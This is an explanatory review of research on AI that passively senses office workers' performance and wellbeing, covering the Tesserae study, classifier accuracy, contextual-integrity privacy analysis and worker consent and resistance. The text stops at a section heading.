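# Vedant Das Swain and Munmun De Choudhury on workers' views of AI that senses performance and wellbeing

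## What the Tesserae study sensed and what it could infer about workers

Vedant Das Swain and Munmun De Choudhury are computer scientists who study artificial intelligence (AI) that estimates how well office workers perform and how they feel. When they did this work, Das Swain was a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology and De Choudhury co-advised him. They had spent several years helping to build such systems before they interviewed 28 workers about whether the systems are acceptable.

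Their research concerns information workers, who mainly handle information, usually at a computer. The data come from passive sensing, in which devices collect behavioural or bodily data automatically. For example, a watch can log heart rate without the person having to do anything, such as fill in a questionnaire. *A Survey of Passive Sensing in the Workplace* (Nepal, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) uses a strict definition that excludes cameras, chest straps and headsets that read brain activity, because workers cannot forget they are there. Researchers then estimate a person's traits or states, such as stress or job performance, from traces of their behaviour, a step called phenotyping.

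### Why the intelligence agencies wanted sensors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for the largest project of this kind that Das Swain and De Choudhury joined. IARPA (2017) announced a programme called MOSAIC (Multimodal Objective Sensing to Assess Individuals with Context) that September. The agencies already assessed their staff from time to time with interviews, cognitive tests and questionnaires. IARPA's summary of the programme, *MOSAIC*, describes these tools as "highly predictive of job performance", but IARPA objected that they miss whatever changes with a person's life and surroundings. Alexis Jeannotte, the programme's manager, made the same point in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches MOSAIC program to better assess the IC workforce*, saying that psychologists give such tests rarely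 and in controlled settings, so an employer may not notice when someone is changing.

IARPA therefore wanted continuous measurement over a whole career, both at work and outside it. The call for bids, quoted in Nextgov's *What the Intelligence Community Wants to Get Out of Tracking Its Workforce*, mentions health and wellness but also the wish to "select the right person for the right job", so decisions about individual employees were part of the purpose from the beginning.

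Lockheed Martin and three universities led the research teams, and two outside laboratories checked the teams' sensors and models. The University of Notre Dame (2017) reported a $7.9 million contract to equip 750 working professionals with sensors for a year. Its team named the study Tesserae, after the small tiles of a mosaic.

### How Tesserae collected its data

*The Tesserae Project* (Mattingly, Gregg and colleagues, 2019), which Das Swain and De Choudhury co-authored, describes the study's set-up. Between January and July 2018, the team enrolled 757 information workers across the United States, including consultants, engineers, administrators and managers, and asked each to take part for a year.

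Participants began with 45 to 60 minutes of questionnaires on job performance, intelligence, personality, mood, anxiety, health, sleep and stress. Each day for the next 56 days, they received a shorter version by text message that took about three minutes. The study treated the answers as the "ground truth" that the sensor data had to predict. This conflicts slightly with the project's aim of improving on questionnaires. Mattingly and colleagues note that self-reports have known biases, but for job performance and mood, a perfect Tesserae model would have reproduced what people wrote about themselves.

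Four streams of data ran alongside the surveys:

- A Garmin wristband recorded heart rate, steps, sleep and the intervals between heartbeats, whose variability is a bodily correlate of stress.
- An app on the participant's own phone logged location, physical activity, and each locking and unlocking of the screen.
- Small Bluetooth transmitters, or beacons, sat at home and on the office desk, and participants carried others on a keychain or in a bag. The phone noted which ones were near. From this the team could work out the length of a commute (last sighting at home to first sighting at work), the time someone spent at their desk, and who was close to whom.
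- Participants also handed over data from Facebook and LinkedIn, and from Instagram and Twitter if they chose.

Four researchers spent ten working days on one corporate campus to enrol 163 participants in the study. Enrolment by video call let one person supervise ten newcomers at once, but webcams failed, people skipped steps in the instructions, and some did not like appearing on video from home. The team posted 37 equipment kits to people who never enrolled and got seven back.

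Pay depended on compliance. Most participants could earn up to $750 if they supplied data at least 80% of the time, with nearly half paid at the very end. At one company, the team held weekly $250 lottery draws instead. Participants who enrolled in person and were paid directly complied best. The lottery seemed to work less well, but the researchers could not separate its effect from differences between companies or from the different way they counted compliance for it.

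To protect privacy, the team gave participants an eight-page technical specification with the five-page consent form, asked them to agree to each data stream separately, and stored their data under random identifiers. Mattingly and colleagues point out that beacons can show that someone is "home" or "at work" without revealing where either place is on a map, but the phone app recorded location anyway, so this protected participants less than it might have. More than halfway through the year, only 38 people, about 5%, had dropped out. The researchers credit the privacy measures, the pay and the unobtrusive devices. However, participants were volunteering for a university study, which is very different from consenting to sensing by their own employer.

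### Sorting higher performers from lower ones

In 2019, Mirjafari, Masaba and colleagues, again including Das Swain and De Choudhury, published the result most directly relevant to IARPA's purpose. *Differentiating Higher and Lower Job Performers in the Workplace Using Mobile Sensing* used between two and eight and a half months of data from 554 Tesserae participants to train a model to tell higher performers from lower ones.

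The researchers first had to separate good workers from poor ones. Participants had filled in four short surveys about their own conduct, covering how proficiently they did their core tasks, whether they met the formal requirements of the job, whether they did helpful things that nobody required, and whether they gossiped, slacked or ignored instructions. These scales have no accepted cut-off between good and poor workers, so the researchers averaged each person's scores and used k-means clustering. This procedure assigns each person to the nearer of two centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. One centre started at the best possible scores and the other at the worst. The procedure put 336 people in the higher group and 218 in the lower.

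The "lower" group was low only relative to the other workers. The average score for task proficiency was 12.55 out of a maximum of 15, and most of the lower group still rated themselves between 3 and 4.5 on a version of that scale rescaled to 5, so many of them were reporting that they had done their work fairly well. The labels did not include the opinions of supervisors or colleagues.

The team computed 296 features from the sensor data, such as the number of phone unlocks between 6 p.m. and midnight or the regularity of heart rate over a week. Higher performers unlocked their phones less on workday evenings, had steadier heart rates and slept more deeply, although they also lay awake longer at night. Among workers who did not supervise anyone, higher performers spent more time at work on weekends. With 296 features and a 5% threshold for statistical significance, a few such differences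 would turn up by chance. It is also not obvious that an employer should want to encourage all of these patterns.

The best model used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 with all sensors, 0.72 with the watch alone and 0.65 with the phone alone.

Mirjafari and colleagues disclose that they shuffled each person's many days of data before splitting them, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. This is a serious limitation, because a model can then do well partly by matching a person's resting heart rate or commute to the label that person had in training. When the researchers tested the classifier on people who were not in the training data, it "did not perform as well as we anticipated", but they give no figure. They suspect bias in the self-reports, but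 the lack of earlier data on those people seems at least as good an explanation. Either way, the 0.83 applies to workers for whom the model already had labelled data, and it is not the accuracy an employer should expect with new staff.

### What an AUROC of 0.83 means for one worker

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This kind of classifier gives every worker a score, and workers who score below a chosen threshold count as low performers. Raising the threshold catches more low performers but also mislabels more higher performers. The curve plots that trade-off across all thresholds, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen higher performer has a better score than a randomly chosen lower performer. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

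If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.83 allows a threshold that classifies about 75% of each group correctly, so 0.83 is not the share of workers the model gets right. The example below applies such a threshold to an imaginary company of 1,000 people, 200 of them low performers. Its numbers do not come from Tesserae.

| | Flagged as low | Not flagged | Total |
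|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 350 people, and 200 of them, or 57%, are not low performers. It correctly flags three quarters of the 200 low performers, which is 150 people, but it also flags a quarter of the other 800, which is 200 people.

Moving the threshold helps only a little. At the setting that Mirjafari and colleagues report in detail, their model flagged 64% of lower performers and 16% of higher ones. In the imaginary company, it would flag 128 people correctly and 128 wrongly, and miss 72 low performers. In their own sample, 80% of the model's flags were correct, but lower performers were common there, 218 of 554. The rarer the trait an employer is looking for, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. Nepal and colleagues, in a survey that Das Swain and De Choudhury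 co-wrote, warn that accuracy figures describe the average, while a single false positive may affect a decision to hire or fire someone.

### Personas, and the gap between feeling and saying

Das Swain and De Choudhury had a larger role in another analysis of the Tesserae data. Project Tesserae lists them as first and last author of the paper on "organizational personas", which starts from the idea that a single behaviour is hard to interpret without knowing more about the person. Staying at one's desk all day, for example, may suit one kind of worker but signal trouble in another. Using 110 days of data on 603 workers, the researchers grouped people into personas that combine personality, as measured by the standard five-trait questionnaire, with patterns of daily activity from the wristband, phone and beacons.

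According to Nepal and colleagues' summary, the activity patterns explained a small but statistically significant part of the differences in task proficiency, and were also associated with helpful and with deviant conduct at work. The link with proficiency is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak for an employer to learn much from someone's routine about how well they do their tasks. A related study by Das Swain, De Choudhury and others followed 249 people over 62 days and compared each person's desk routine with the routines usual in their organisation. Personality and this "routine fit" together explained up to 28% of the differences in how fully people met the requirements of their job. That is respectable for research on human behaviour, but it leaves nearly three quarters of the differences unexplained, and part of the 28% came from personality, which was measured by questionnaire.

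Both studies suggest that daily routine is related to performance, and that the same routine can mean different things for different people and in different offices. The effects are modest, which can be enough for research on groups, but neither study gives much support for scoring individual workers.

In 2022 Das Swain, De Choudhury and colleagues re-examined the use of questionnaires to train AI, since a worker may report feeling calm while their body shows signs of stress. They called this mismatch a "semantic gap" and compared models trained on self-reports with models trained on bodily arousal. *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp* (2023) cites their central finding, that predictive performance depended on which of the two measures the researchers chose as the standard. Psychological signals, such as the language people use, worked better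 for predicting self-reported stress and anxiety, while behavioural signals, such as sleep, worked better for predicting arousal.

"Stress" in a vendor's dashboard could mean the stress a worker would report or the physical signs of stress, and a system that measures one well may measure the other poorly. A worker who disputes the score might be right about their feelings even if it accurately reflects their physical state. This ambiguity also complicates the hope that sensors could be an objective alternative to asking people, because someone still has to decide which measure the sensors should match.

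### How accurate workplace sensing is now

The Tesserae models date from 2018 and 2019. In 2022, Booth, Vrzakova and colleagues used the same data for a stricter test of predicting daily stress, in *Toward Robust Stress Prediction in the Age of Wearables*. They found that earlier studies had often made prediction easier by putting the same person's data in both the training and test sets, reducing stress to "high" and "low", or dropping days of middling stress, which are the hardest to classify. Booth and colleagues kept every level of stress and tested only on people whose data had not been used in training. They used 28,226 daily reports from 597 workers, who had rated their current stress from 1 to 5.

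The best model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with each worker's reported ups and downs, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the model ordered that person's days perfectly. Garmin's own stress score, which wearers see on the watch, had a correlation of 0.00. Adding one anxiety questionnaire from the start of the study raised the model's correlation to 0.25. The most useful single feature by far was whether the person had gone to work that day.

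To compare its results with other research, the team also ran the easier version of the task, which split each person's days into low and high stress. Accuracy was 62%. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.75, close to the 0.77 reported in an earlier study. Results from the same sensors and workers can therefore look weak or decent depending on how researchers define the task.

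More recent figures should be read with that in mind. Pareja Bernal, Ben Souissi and Golz (2026), in *Machine learning-based detection of workplace stress using wearable and multimodal data*, reviewed about twenty studies published between 2017 and 2025 and found accuracies from 58% to 99%. In one study, which recorded brain activity, heart-rate variability and skin conductance, accuracy ranged from 58% to 80% depending on the choice of model. The reviewers conclude that such models can detect workplace stress effectively, especially in high-risk occupations, but they also report small samples and little diversity, with no studies from Africa or South America. Most of the studies used their own datasets, so comparing 99% in one with 70% in another gives little indication of which system is better. The review covers stress and not job performance, and its percentages cannot be converted into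 Booth and colleagues' correlations. Newer sensors may well do better than a 2018 wristband, but to know how a system will work on its own staff, an employer would have to test it on people whose data was not used to train it, at every level of stress they report.

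## What 28 information workers found acceptable

Workers may not want a system even if it is accurate. Das Swain separates the usefulness of passive sensing from the acceptability of deploying it at work in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, printed in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Vedant Das Swain* (2023). The Tesserae papers mostly concern usefulness. He studied acceptability with Lan Gao, William Wood, Srikruthi Matli, Gregory Abowd and Munmun De Choudhury in *Algorithmic Power or Punishment* (2023), which they presented at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction.

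The researchers use the term passive sensing enabled AI (PSAI) for AI that infers a worker's performance or wellbeing from passively sensed data. An inference is a conclusion the AI draws from raw data, such as "stressed" from a heart rate. The researchers wanted to know whether data subjects, the people the data describe, could find such systems acceptable, and on what terms.

### How the researchers asked

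They held scenario-based interviews with 28 information workers. In such interviews, the researcher describes a situation and asks how the participant would respond, so participants can discuss systems their employers have never installed. When someone answers "it depends", the interviewer can also ask what it depends on, which is hard to do in a questionnaire with fixed answers.

The study was separate from Tesserae, though people often link the two because Das Swain and De Choudhury worked on both and Das Swain lists both among the selected publications on his website. IARPA funded Tesserae, while Cisco and Georgia Tech funded this study. Cisco sells networking and videoconferencing products to employers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, although the findings would do little to promote staff monitoring.

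Twenty-eight interviews can show the range of reasons workers have for accepting or rejecting PSAI, but not how common each reason is, so they don't support claims about what "most workers" want. The participants were also responding to scenarios, and their views might change with a real system. They might stop noticing one they had objected to after a month, or turn against one they had accepted after the first bad score.

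### Contextual integrity and one worker's sleep

The researchers analysed the interviews using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public. Theories that equate privacy with secrecy do little to explain this. In her theory, people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting it came from.

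The 2004 version has two kinds of norm, and breaking either kind violates privacy. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates them with everyday cases. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal or ask about in a given setting. A patient discusses her physical condition with her doctor but not her investments, and does the opposite with her financial adviser. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go next. Friends may tell each other almost anything, but a friend who repeats it to a third person breaks one of these norms.

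Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow of information by five parts: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes. She calls these conditions "transmission principles", such as consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion and sale. If a description leaves out any of the five parts, people may fill the gap differently and so judge different practices.

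Suppose a worker called Ana wears a watch that records her sleep. At first only she sees the results. Then her employer connects the watch to a system that shows her results to her supervisor.

| Part of the flow | Ana sees her sleep data | Her supervisor sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Sender | The watch's app | The employer's system |
| Recipient | Ana | Her supervisor |
| Type of information | Hours slept | Hours slept |
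| Conditions | She looks when she likes and can delete it | The system sends it every morning |

The data are identical in both cases, so asking whether sleep data are "sensitive" would not distinguish between them. The cases differ in the sender, the recipient and the conditions. Few offices expect staff to report their sleep to the boss, so the second flow probably breaks a norm of appropriateness. It also breaks a norm of distribution, because information Ana gathered for herself has gone to somebody else. If Ana told her supervisor that she was sleeping badly and asked to start later, the supervisor would learn much the same thing, but Ana would have decided what to say and when.

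Nissenbaum holds that a broken norm is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove the flow of information is wrong, since some new flows do a lot of good. She then asks whose interests the flow serves, how it affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it helps or harms the purposes of the setting. In medicine, for example, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away. Ana might likewise leave her watch in a drawer, so that neither she nor her supervisor would learn anything from it.

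The example gets harder if the system never shows the supervisor Ana's hours of sleep, only a prediction that she will perform poorly this week. That is a different type of information, and Ana did not obviously agree to a forecast of her work by agreeing to have her sleep recorded. Nissenbaum asks more generally whether the norms for raw data are sufficient for what a computer infers from them. She finds data such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates even harder, because they seem to have no meaning of their own and so no privacy norm applies to them. Similarly, a worker might see no harm in letting an employer count phone unlocks, but Mirjafari and colleagues used them, among other features, to separate higher performers from lower ones.

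Researchers can also build surveys from the five parts. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) describes the usual method, in which participants rate many short descriptions of data use and researchers randomly vary details such as the recipient and the purpose. With enough answers, researchers can estimate how much each change matters. Such a survey could show how many workers object to a supervisor seeing their sleep data, which the 28 interviews cannot. The interviews are better for finding objections that the researchers did not think to include.

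### What workers would let the AI sense and infer

Participants judged whether PSAI was appropriate based on its consequences for their job, its effect on the boundary between work and personal life, and whether it preserved their flexibility.

Job consequences do not fit neatly into the five parts of a flow. Ana's supervisor could receive the same data under the same conditions and use them either to lighten her workload or to pass her over for promotion. Nissenbaum says that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth part, how the recipient uses the information, and that she is increasingly persuaded. The interviews seem to support Datta's proposal. One could instead write the permitted use into the conditions, but a description that omits it leaves out something these workers cared about a great deal.

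Participants disagreed about whether the AI should sense data from outside work. The fullest public account is Georgia Tech's *Examining the Boundaries of Using AI 'Sensing' to Understand Office Workers’ Performance*, in which Das Swain paraphrases both sides. Some workers wanted the AI to sense only their work. They do not discuss their personal life with their supervisor, so "why should this machine be sensing that type of information?" Others thought work data would tell them little, which Das Swain puts as "I already know what I'm doing at work, so give me more data". Sleep and commute data could show them how the rest of their day affected their work.

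Das Swain adds that both groups wanted insights for themselves and differed over which data would provide them. That explanation is probably incomplete. Workers who favored sensing only work compared the machine to a supervisor, while those who favored wider sensing treated it more like a private diary, so some of the disagreement may come from imagining different recipients. A worker could consistently want sleep data for her own use and want anything her boss sees to be based only on work data.

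The Tesserae results do not show which group would get the more useful system. Sleep differed between higher and lower performers, but the best single predictor of daily stress was whether someone had gone to work, which an employer usually knows already. Das Swain concludes that no single design will suit everyone.

According to Georgia Tech, it is often acceptable to monitor what people do on their work devices, but workers may be harder to persuade when the app has to run on their own. Unlike a company laptop that is shut at the end of the day, a worker's own phone stays with her all evening. Tesserae ran its app on participants' own phones, so an employer who copied that design may find workers less willing to accept it.

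Workers may accept monitoring on a company laptop because they have thought about it and found it reasonable, or because they are used to it, so their acceptance does not make it fair. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default because she presumes that they reflect a settled compromise between different interests, but she concedes that critics may call this naive and argue that practices become established because powerful people favour them. Her full method has nine steps, and the last four are for judging whether a practice is justified and deciding what to do about it. Kumar and colleagues find that research on human-computer interaction has mostly stopped at describing the norms. This omission is serious in a workplace because the employer usually decided what would become normal.

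Webcams raised a different problem when people worked from home. Das Swain said that technologies can now "breach physical boundaries", and that a worker using a webcam at home may have to close doors and blur the background. Unlike a camera in an office, the webcam may film a kitchen or someone outside the company, such as a child. Nissenbaum points out that cameras also remove reciprocity, because people on camera cannot see who is watching them, whereas they can see a supervisor who walks past their desk. Having to prepare the room for a camera also illustrates why Nepal and colleagues left cameras out of their definition of passive sensing.

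Flexibility is the freedom to decide when, where and how to work. PSAI could reduce it by treating one routine as normal. For example, a father might collect his children at three and finish his work after they are in bed. A system trained on office hours might classify him as absent in the afternoon and overworked at night, even though he is only using the freedom his job gives him. If the score affected his pay, he might start keeping office hours to improve it, even if he worked less well that way. Das Swain said more generally that people do not want algorithms to make them feel dehumanised.

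### Who else could see the inferences

Participants thought that PSAI inferences could be shared with selected people if workers could negotiate the inferences first. Colleagues on a project need to know some things about each other's work, and a manager can hardly move a deadline without knowing that someone is struggling.

According to Georgia Tech, participants felt strongly that workers should have enough time to make changes and provide context after a machine predicts something about their performance or wellbeing. Das Swain said others might see the data "only at a later point, if at all", and then to help. For example, if the AI inferred that a worker was overloaded, she would see that inference first. She could drop a task or explain that the busy period ends on Friday, and her supervisor would find out later or not at all.

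In Nissenbaum's terms, this is a transmission principle, and it requires more than initial consent. A worker who agrees to sensing in January cannot know what the system will conclude about her in June, so negotiation happens once there is a conclusion for her to dispute.

The example in the account is a worker on paternity leave who has to change project deadlines. Sensors might correctly record that he is doing less work, but it would be a mistake to treat this as poor performance. More accurate sensors would not prevent that mistake, because the system would still lack the reason for the change. Negotiation would also help with ordinary classifier errors. In the imaginary company described earlier, the 200 people the system wrongly flagged could object before a manager saw the result.

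But those 200 people would then have to explain themselves because of the system's mistakes. A worker whose sleep has changed because of an illness or a divorce might also prefer a bad score to telling her employer why. Negotiation protects her only if she can stop the inference from going further without giving a reason, and it is not clear that many employers would agree to that. Das Swain's more basic "red flag" was that these technologies give users no way to understand the newer kinds of personal data that they collect and store at work. A worker can hardly negotiate an inference if she does not know what it came from.

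This also helps explain the paper's title, which most naturally means that an inference gives a worker power when she can use it for her own ends, such as showing that her workload is unreasonable, and becomes a punishment when someone uses it against her, perhaps in a performance review. Even a perfectly accurate stress score could be used either way. The word "power" also suggests the imbalance between employees and employers. Das Swain said that employees have less power, and that the gap will widen if employers keep getting more information about them.

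He said the aim was to make the technology "work for the workers, as opposed to making them work for the technology". The abstract of his February 2024 talk at C4TBH (2024), a research centre on technology and behavioural health, repeats the concern that workers will "end up working for behavioral health tools". Workers do this in small ways when they close doors for a webcam or explain their leave to an algorithm.

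### Earlier focus groups on measuring productivity

Office workers had raised similar objections before the pandemic made working from home common. In *Worker Perspectives on Incorporating Artificial Intelligence into Office Workspaces*, Fukumura, Gray and colleagues (2021) report on six focus groups held between January and May 2019. Of the 45 participants, 27 worked for the design and engineering firm Arup, in Los Angeles or London, and 18 were non-teaching staff at the University of Southern California. The researchers asked them to imagine an AI workstation that could adjust the lighting and temperature or prompt them to improve their posture.

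Participants kept returning to productivity, although the interview guide did not focus on it. They wanted AI to support their productivity without interrupting them, but did not want it to monitor or measure their productivity, mainly because they expected it to get the answer wrong. One man said that he sometimes did his best thinking away from the computer, "staring into the void". A woman said that when she was avoiding work, she would check her emails all day. A system that counted typing could record his thinking as idleness and her procrastination as work. Another participant pointed out that a worker, a boss and a company may each define a productive day differently, so someone would have to choose the definition even if the sensors were perfect.

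This sounds stricter than the position of the 28 interviewees, who would allow some inferences about performance under the right conditions. But the focus groups also included people who wanted such data for themselves. One woman wanted to know when in the day she was most productive, so that she could work that way more often. A man suggested asking people to score their own productivity and then looking for patterns in the data. Another said that he would "definitely" accept data collection solely for health and wellbeing, but that "Big Brother" management might be counterproductive. As in the later interviews, whether people accepted data collection depended largely on who received the data and how they used them.

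Participants also differed widely in how much they would share. One man, tired of overheating at his desk, would "sign away any information" to make it stop, while a woman wanted the system to keep nothing for longer than five minutes. Fukumura and colleagues noticed that people whose workspace caused them problems, such as back pain or tendonitis, were more open to a system that required more of them. This suggests that what a worker will accept depends partly on whether the system would solve a problem she has.

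The two studies support each other to some extent, since different teams asked different workers about different technologies. Neither sample represents office workers in general, and Fukumura and colleagues recruited theirs through their own professional circles. Their moderators were developing AI for offices and introduced it as a way to make work healthier, which may have encouraged favourable answers. That makes participants' resistance to measuring productivity more convincing, especially since they raised it in a conversation meant to be about lighting, temperature and posture.

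## Whether workers can consent or object when the employer holds the power

The 28 interviewees wanted to negotiate what the AI concluded about them, but workers are in a weak position to negotiate with an employer who can fire them. They depend on their employer for income and, in the United States, often for health insurance, so some may agree to sensing because refusing looks risky. Das Swain expects this imbalance of power to grow as employers gather more data. But he told Georgia Tech that employers and employees both need better insight into work, so he is not arguing that employers should give up sensing.

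An employer can learn more about workers from the sensors it already has. In *A Systematic Review of Biometric Monitoring in the Workplace*, Awumey, Das and Forlizzi (2024) reviewed 129 papers on AI that monitors workers' bodies and found systems that could infer more than their stated purpose required. One team modeled older workers' metabolic rate to improve their performance at work, and the model could also estimate their age, gender and fitness. Other researchers warn that movement data and brain recordings may reveal musculoskeletal disorders or mental illness.

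### What stands in the way of a free yes or no

Consent is meaningful if people know what they are agreeing to, can refuse, and can change their minds later. Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, used a stricter test from Planned Parenthood, a US sexual health organisation, which says that consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The researchers held six focus groups with 15 people from the US, UK, Canada and India, including managers, AI builders, legal professionals and people with experience of union organising. (Rescheduling left one of the "groups" with a single member.)

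They asked participants to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, an invented app that collects data from a work device and a wearable sensor and tells workers about their wellbeing. Nobody has to use Amellio, but managers encourage it. Participants then discussed three possible improvements: a clearer consent screen with separate choices, a conversation with their manager and one of the app's developers, and a government policy on employee health data.

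The conversation with the manager was meant to give workers room to negotiate. Some participants valued the chance to ask questions, but one said that attending would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another worried about the app because they were autistic, but did not want to tell a manager this. The 28 interviewees had wanted time to provide such context, but this participant felt unsafe sharing it.

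Participants also doubted they could find out what they were agreeing to. One said that even if Amellio kept its data secret from management, the employer might have other monitoring software on the same computer. A former union organiser said workers often believe HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds their employer, when it generally does not. Others pointed out that apps ask for consent once, at the start, and then offer no obvious way to review it.

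Some of these problems have technical solutions. An app could ask for each kind of data separately, send a weekly summary of what it has shared, and remind people every so often that they can leave. But participants who had built AI doubted that a system could always drop one stream of data and still work, and nobody can get insights about their sleep without providing sleep data. Frequent requests for consent may also backfire. One participant compared them to cookie notices, which people end up accepting or rejecting without reading.

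Better screens would not make a worker less dependent on the employer, so participants proposed changes to the workplace as well:

- Workers would have to opt in, with no penalty for staying out, and managers would not know who had joined.
- Several workers would meet the manager together, or talk to a mentor who did not supervise them.
- An outside body would hold the employer to its promises, and workers could have their data erased when they left.
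- Workers would get health insurance from somewhere other than their employer.

Hiding the list of users from managers seems especially useful because it makes saying no less risky. This would be hard to do in a team of four, or with a wristband that everyone can see.

The participants were all white or Asian and highly educated, and most worked in technology. Chowdhary and colleagues acknowledge that more typical workers may know much less about data systems. Those workers would probably find it even harder to give informed consent, though they might also worry less. Participants disagreed about whether enthusiasm matters to consent, since people often accept a service they distrust because they want what it offers. One participant thought that offering the app to all employees would be fine, but that singling someone out would be coercive.

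### What managers, builders and workers expected to happen

For *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?* (2023), Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues interviewed 33 people, 11 from each of three groups. "Organizational governors" worked in areas such as human resources, law and company leadership, and could influence whether an employer adopts wellbeing-sensing technology. AI builders designed, researched or developed it. Data subjects were the people whose data it would collect. Each participant saw four storyboards, short comic strips in which an app senses a problem at work, such as overwork or low mood, and helps to solve it.

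This study is not independent of the one on consent. Both came from Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells workplace software, and the teams shared five members. One of them, Koustuv Saha, had earlier published with De Choudhury. Every storyboard ended happily, and the researchers suspect that some participants thought they were testing a product and gave kinder answers. However, when participants could not think of a concern, the interviewer showed them a list of possible harms, which could have drawn out more criticism. The study is therefore better evidence of what could go wrong than of how much workers worry about it.

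Participants in all three groups thought an employer might use wellbeing data for other purposes. One builder said this could happen "fairly easily without anyone even noticing", because employees have no effective way to report a manager to someone higher up. Workers might also write more cautiously if they knew software was reading their messages, which would make the workplace less open. A governor worried that managers would see a dip in women's data during their periods and conclude that women were less productive or less committed.

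The governors' doubts matter because they are the people who would write the rules. One said a company's policy would most likely be unfair to employees because the company has the power and makes the policy. Others would rely on company culture, including a "creepiness factor" for judging when an employer has gone too far. But they noted that culture can change quickly with new leadership, while the data already collected may remain.

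The main difficulty in relationships at work was that a manager has to look after staff and also judge them. One worker imagined a manager seeing that she was busy and keeping her off a project she badly wanted. She would lose the project even if the manager meant well and the app was right about her hours. Another imagined a bonus going to whoever stayed connected longest, even if that person was chatting on Facebook.

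The app could also give bad advice. Someone hoping for promotion may not want to take a break, and someone tired because of a teething baby will get little from tips about energy at work. One builder mentioned women in India who stay late to avoid trouble at home, and a reminder to leave could make things worse for them. Another said she would feel "gaslit" if an app told her she was struggling when she knew she was doing well.

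Yet some workers wanted the app, and a few of them wanted their manager to see the data. One came from a culture where people feel ashamed to raise problems like long hours, and said that "half the battle is bringing up the issue". If the app showed her manager her hours, she wouldn't have to raise the issue herself. Another had taken on so many projects to prove himself that he kept working while ill with typhoid, and thought a warning might have stopped him. Others thought data on a whole team's overtime could support a request to hire another person. These benefits are harder to get from a private fitness tracker, because they depend on someone else at work seeing the data.

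### How workers resist

Interviews about imaginary apps cannot show what people do when they dislike a real one. In *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2024) studied workers' accounts of surveillance they had experienced, coding 200 Reddit posts and interviewing ten workers. The workers came from a range of sectors, and their employers often did not tell them how the monitoring worked or give them any say in it.

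Some workers quit, but most of the resistance was smaller. They complained to each other, compared notes and found technical workarounds. A worker can, for instance, keep a mouse moving to look busy. This gives some relief from a crude activity score, but the monitoring continues, and each worker has to keep up the trick alone and hope nobody notices. It also spoils the data, so an employer that forces monitoring on people may learn less than it expects. A wristband that measures heart rate would be much harder to fool, although a worker could leave it uncharged.

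People who post about surveillance on Reddit are more likely than others to be angry about it, so 200 posts are weak evidence of how common resistance is. Even in this sample, some workers accepted certain kinds of monitoring. Sum and colleagues found limits to what unions and the law currently do for workers, and they want researchers to support worker-led tools and policies.

### What surveys and experiments have measured

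Jansen, Noorda and colleagues (2026), in *Watched but Not Seen*, tested whether monitoring makes employees feel overlooked as people, using surveys of 3,089 people in the Netherlands from 2018 and 2020. Respondents said whether anyone or anything monitored their presence, activity, performance and compliance with procedures. They also rated statements from 1 to 5, including one that their supervisor cared only about performance and not about their opinions.

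Each additional aspect that devices monitored was associated with a 0.047-point increase in feeling unrecognised at work, after the researchers accounted for education, type of contract and other differences. An employee monitored by devices in all four ways would score about 0.19 points higher than a similar employee with no device monitoring, a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The full model explained less than 4% of the variation between employees.

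The rise for monitoring by supervisors was 0.016, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Jansen and colleagues say this supports their view that electronic monitoring does more damage than human oversight. But the published margins of error are wide enough that the gap between the two figures could be due to chance. Employers who pay little attention to their staff may also be more likely to install devices. The devices included time clocks and cameras, so the results do not show how people respond to an AI that estimates their stress.

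Working conditions seem to vary with the type of monitoring. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in a working paper for the European Commission, compared ten forms of digital oversight across the EU. Workers whose employers tracked them physically, with cameras, wearables or GPS, had less autonomy, more intense work and less control over their hours. Monitoring of digital activity had weaker links with poor conditions, or none. Tesserae combined both kinds. In the US, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that workers under more intensive productivity monitoring reported more anxiety, more pressure to work at an unsafe speed and more injuries. These findings are also associations, and employers may monitor dangerous jobs more.

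Experiments can separate cause from effect, but those done so far have addressed narrower questions. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures and randomly assigned each to be told that ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge the captions. People who expected the AI judge wrote longer captions in less time, but the quality was lower relative to length. An employer who switched to automated assessment might get more output but worse work. The experiment tested only the assessment of finished work and involved no sensing.

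Workers do not always react badly to AI management, as *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports. The finding might reassure an employer, but it is also a reason not to treat steady motivation as proof that workers are getting a fair deal.

### Individual choice, collective bargaining or no deployment

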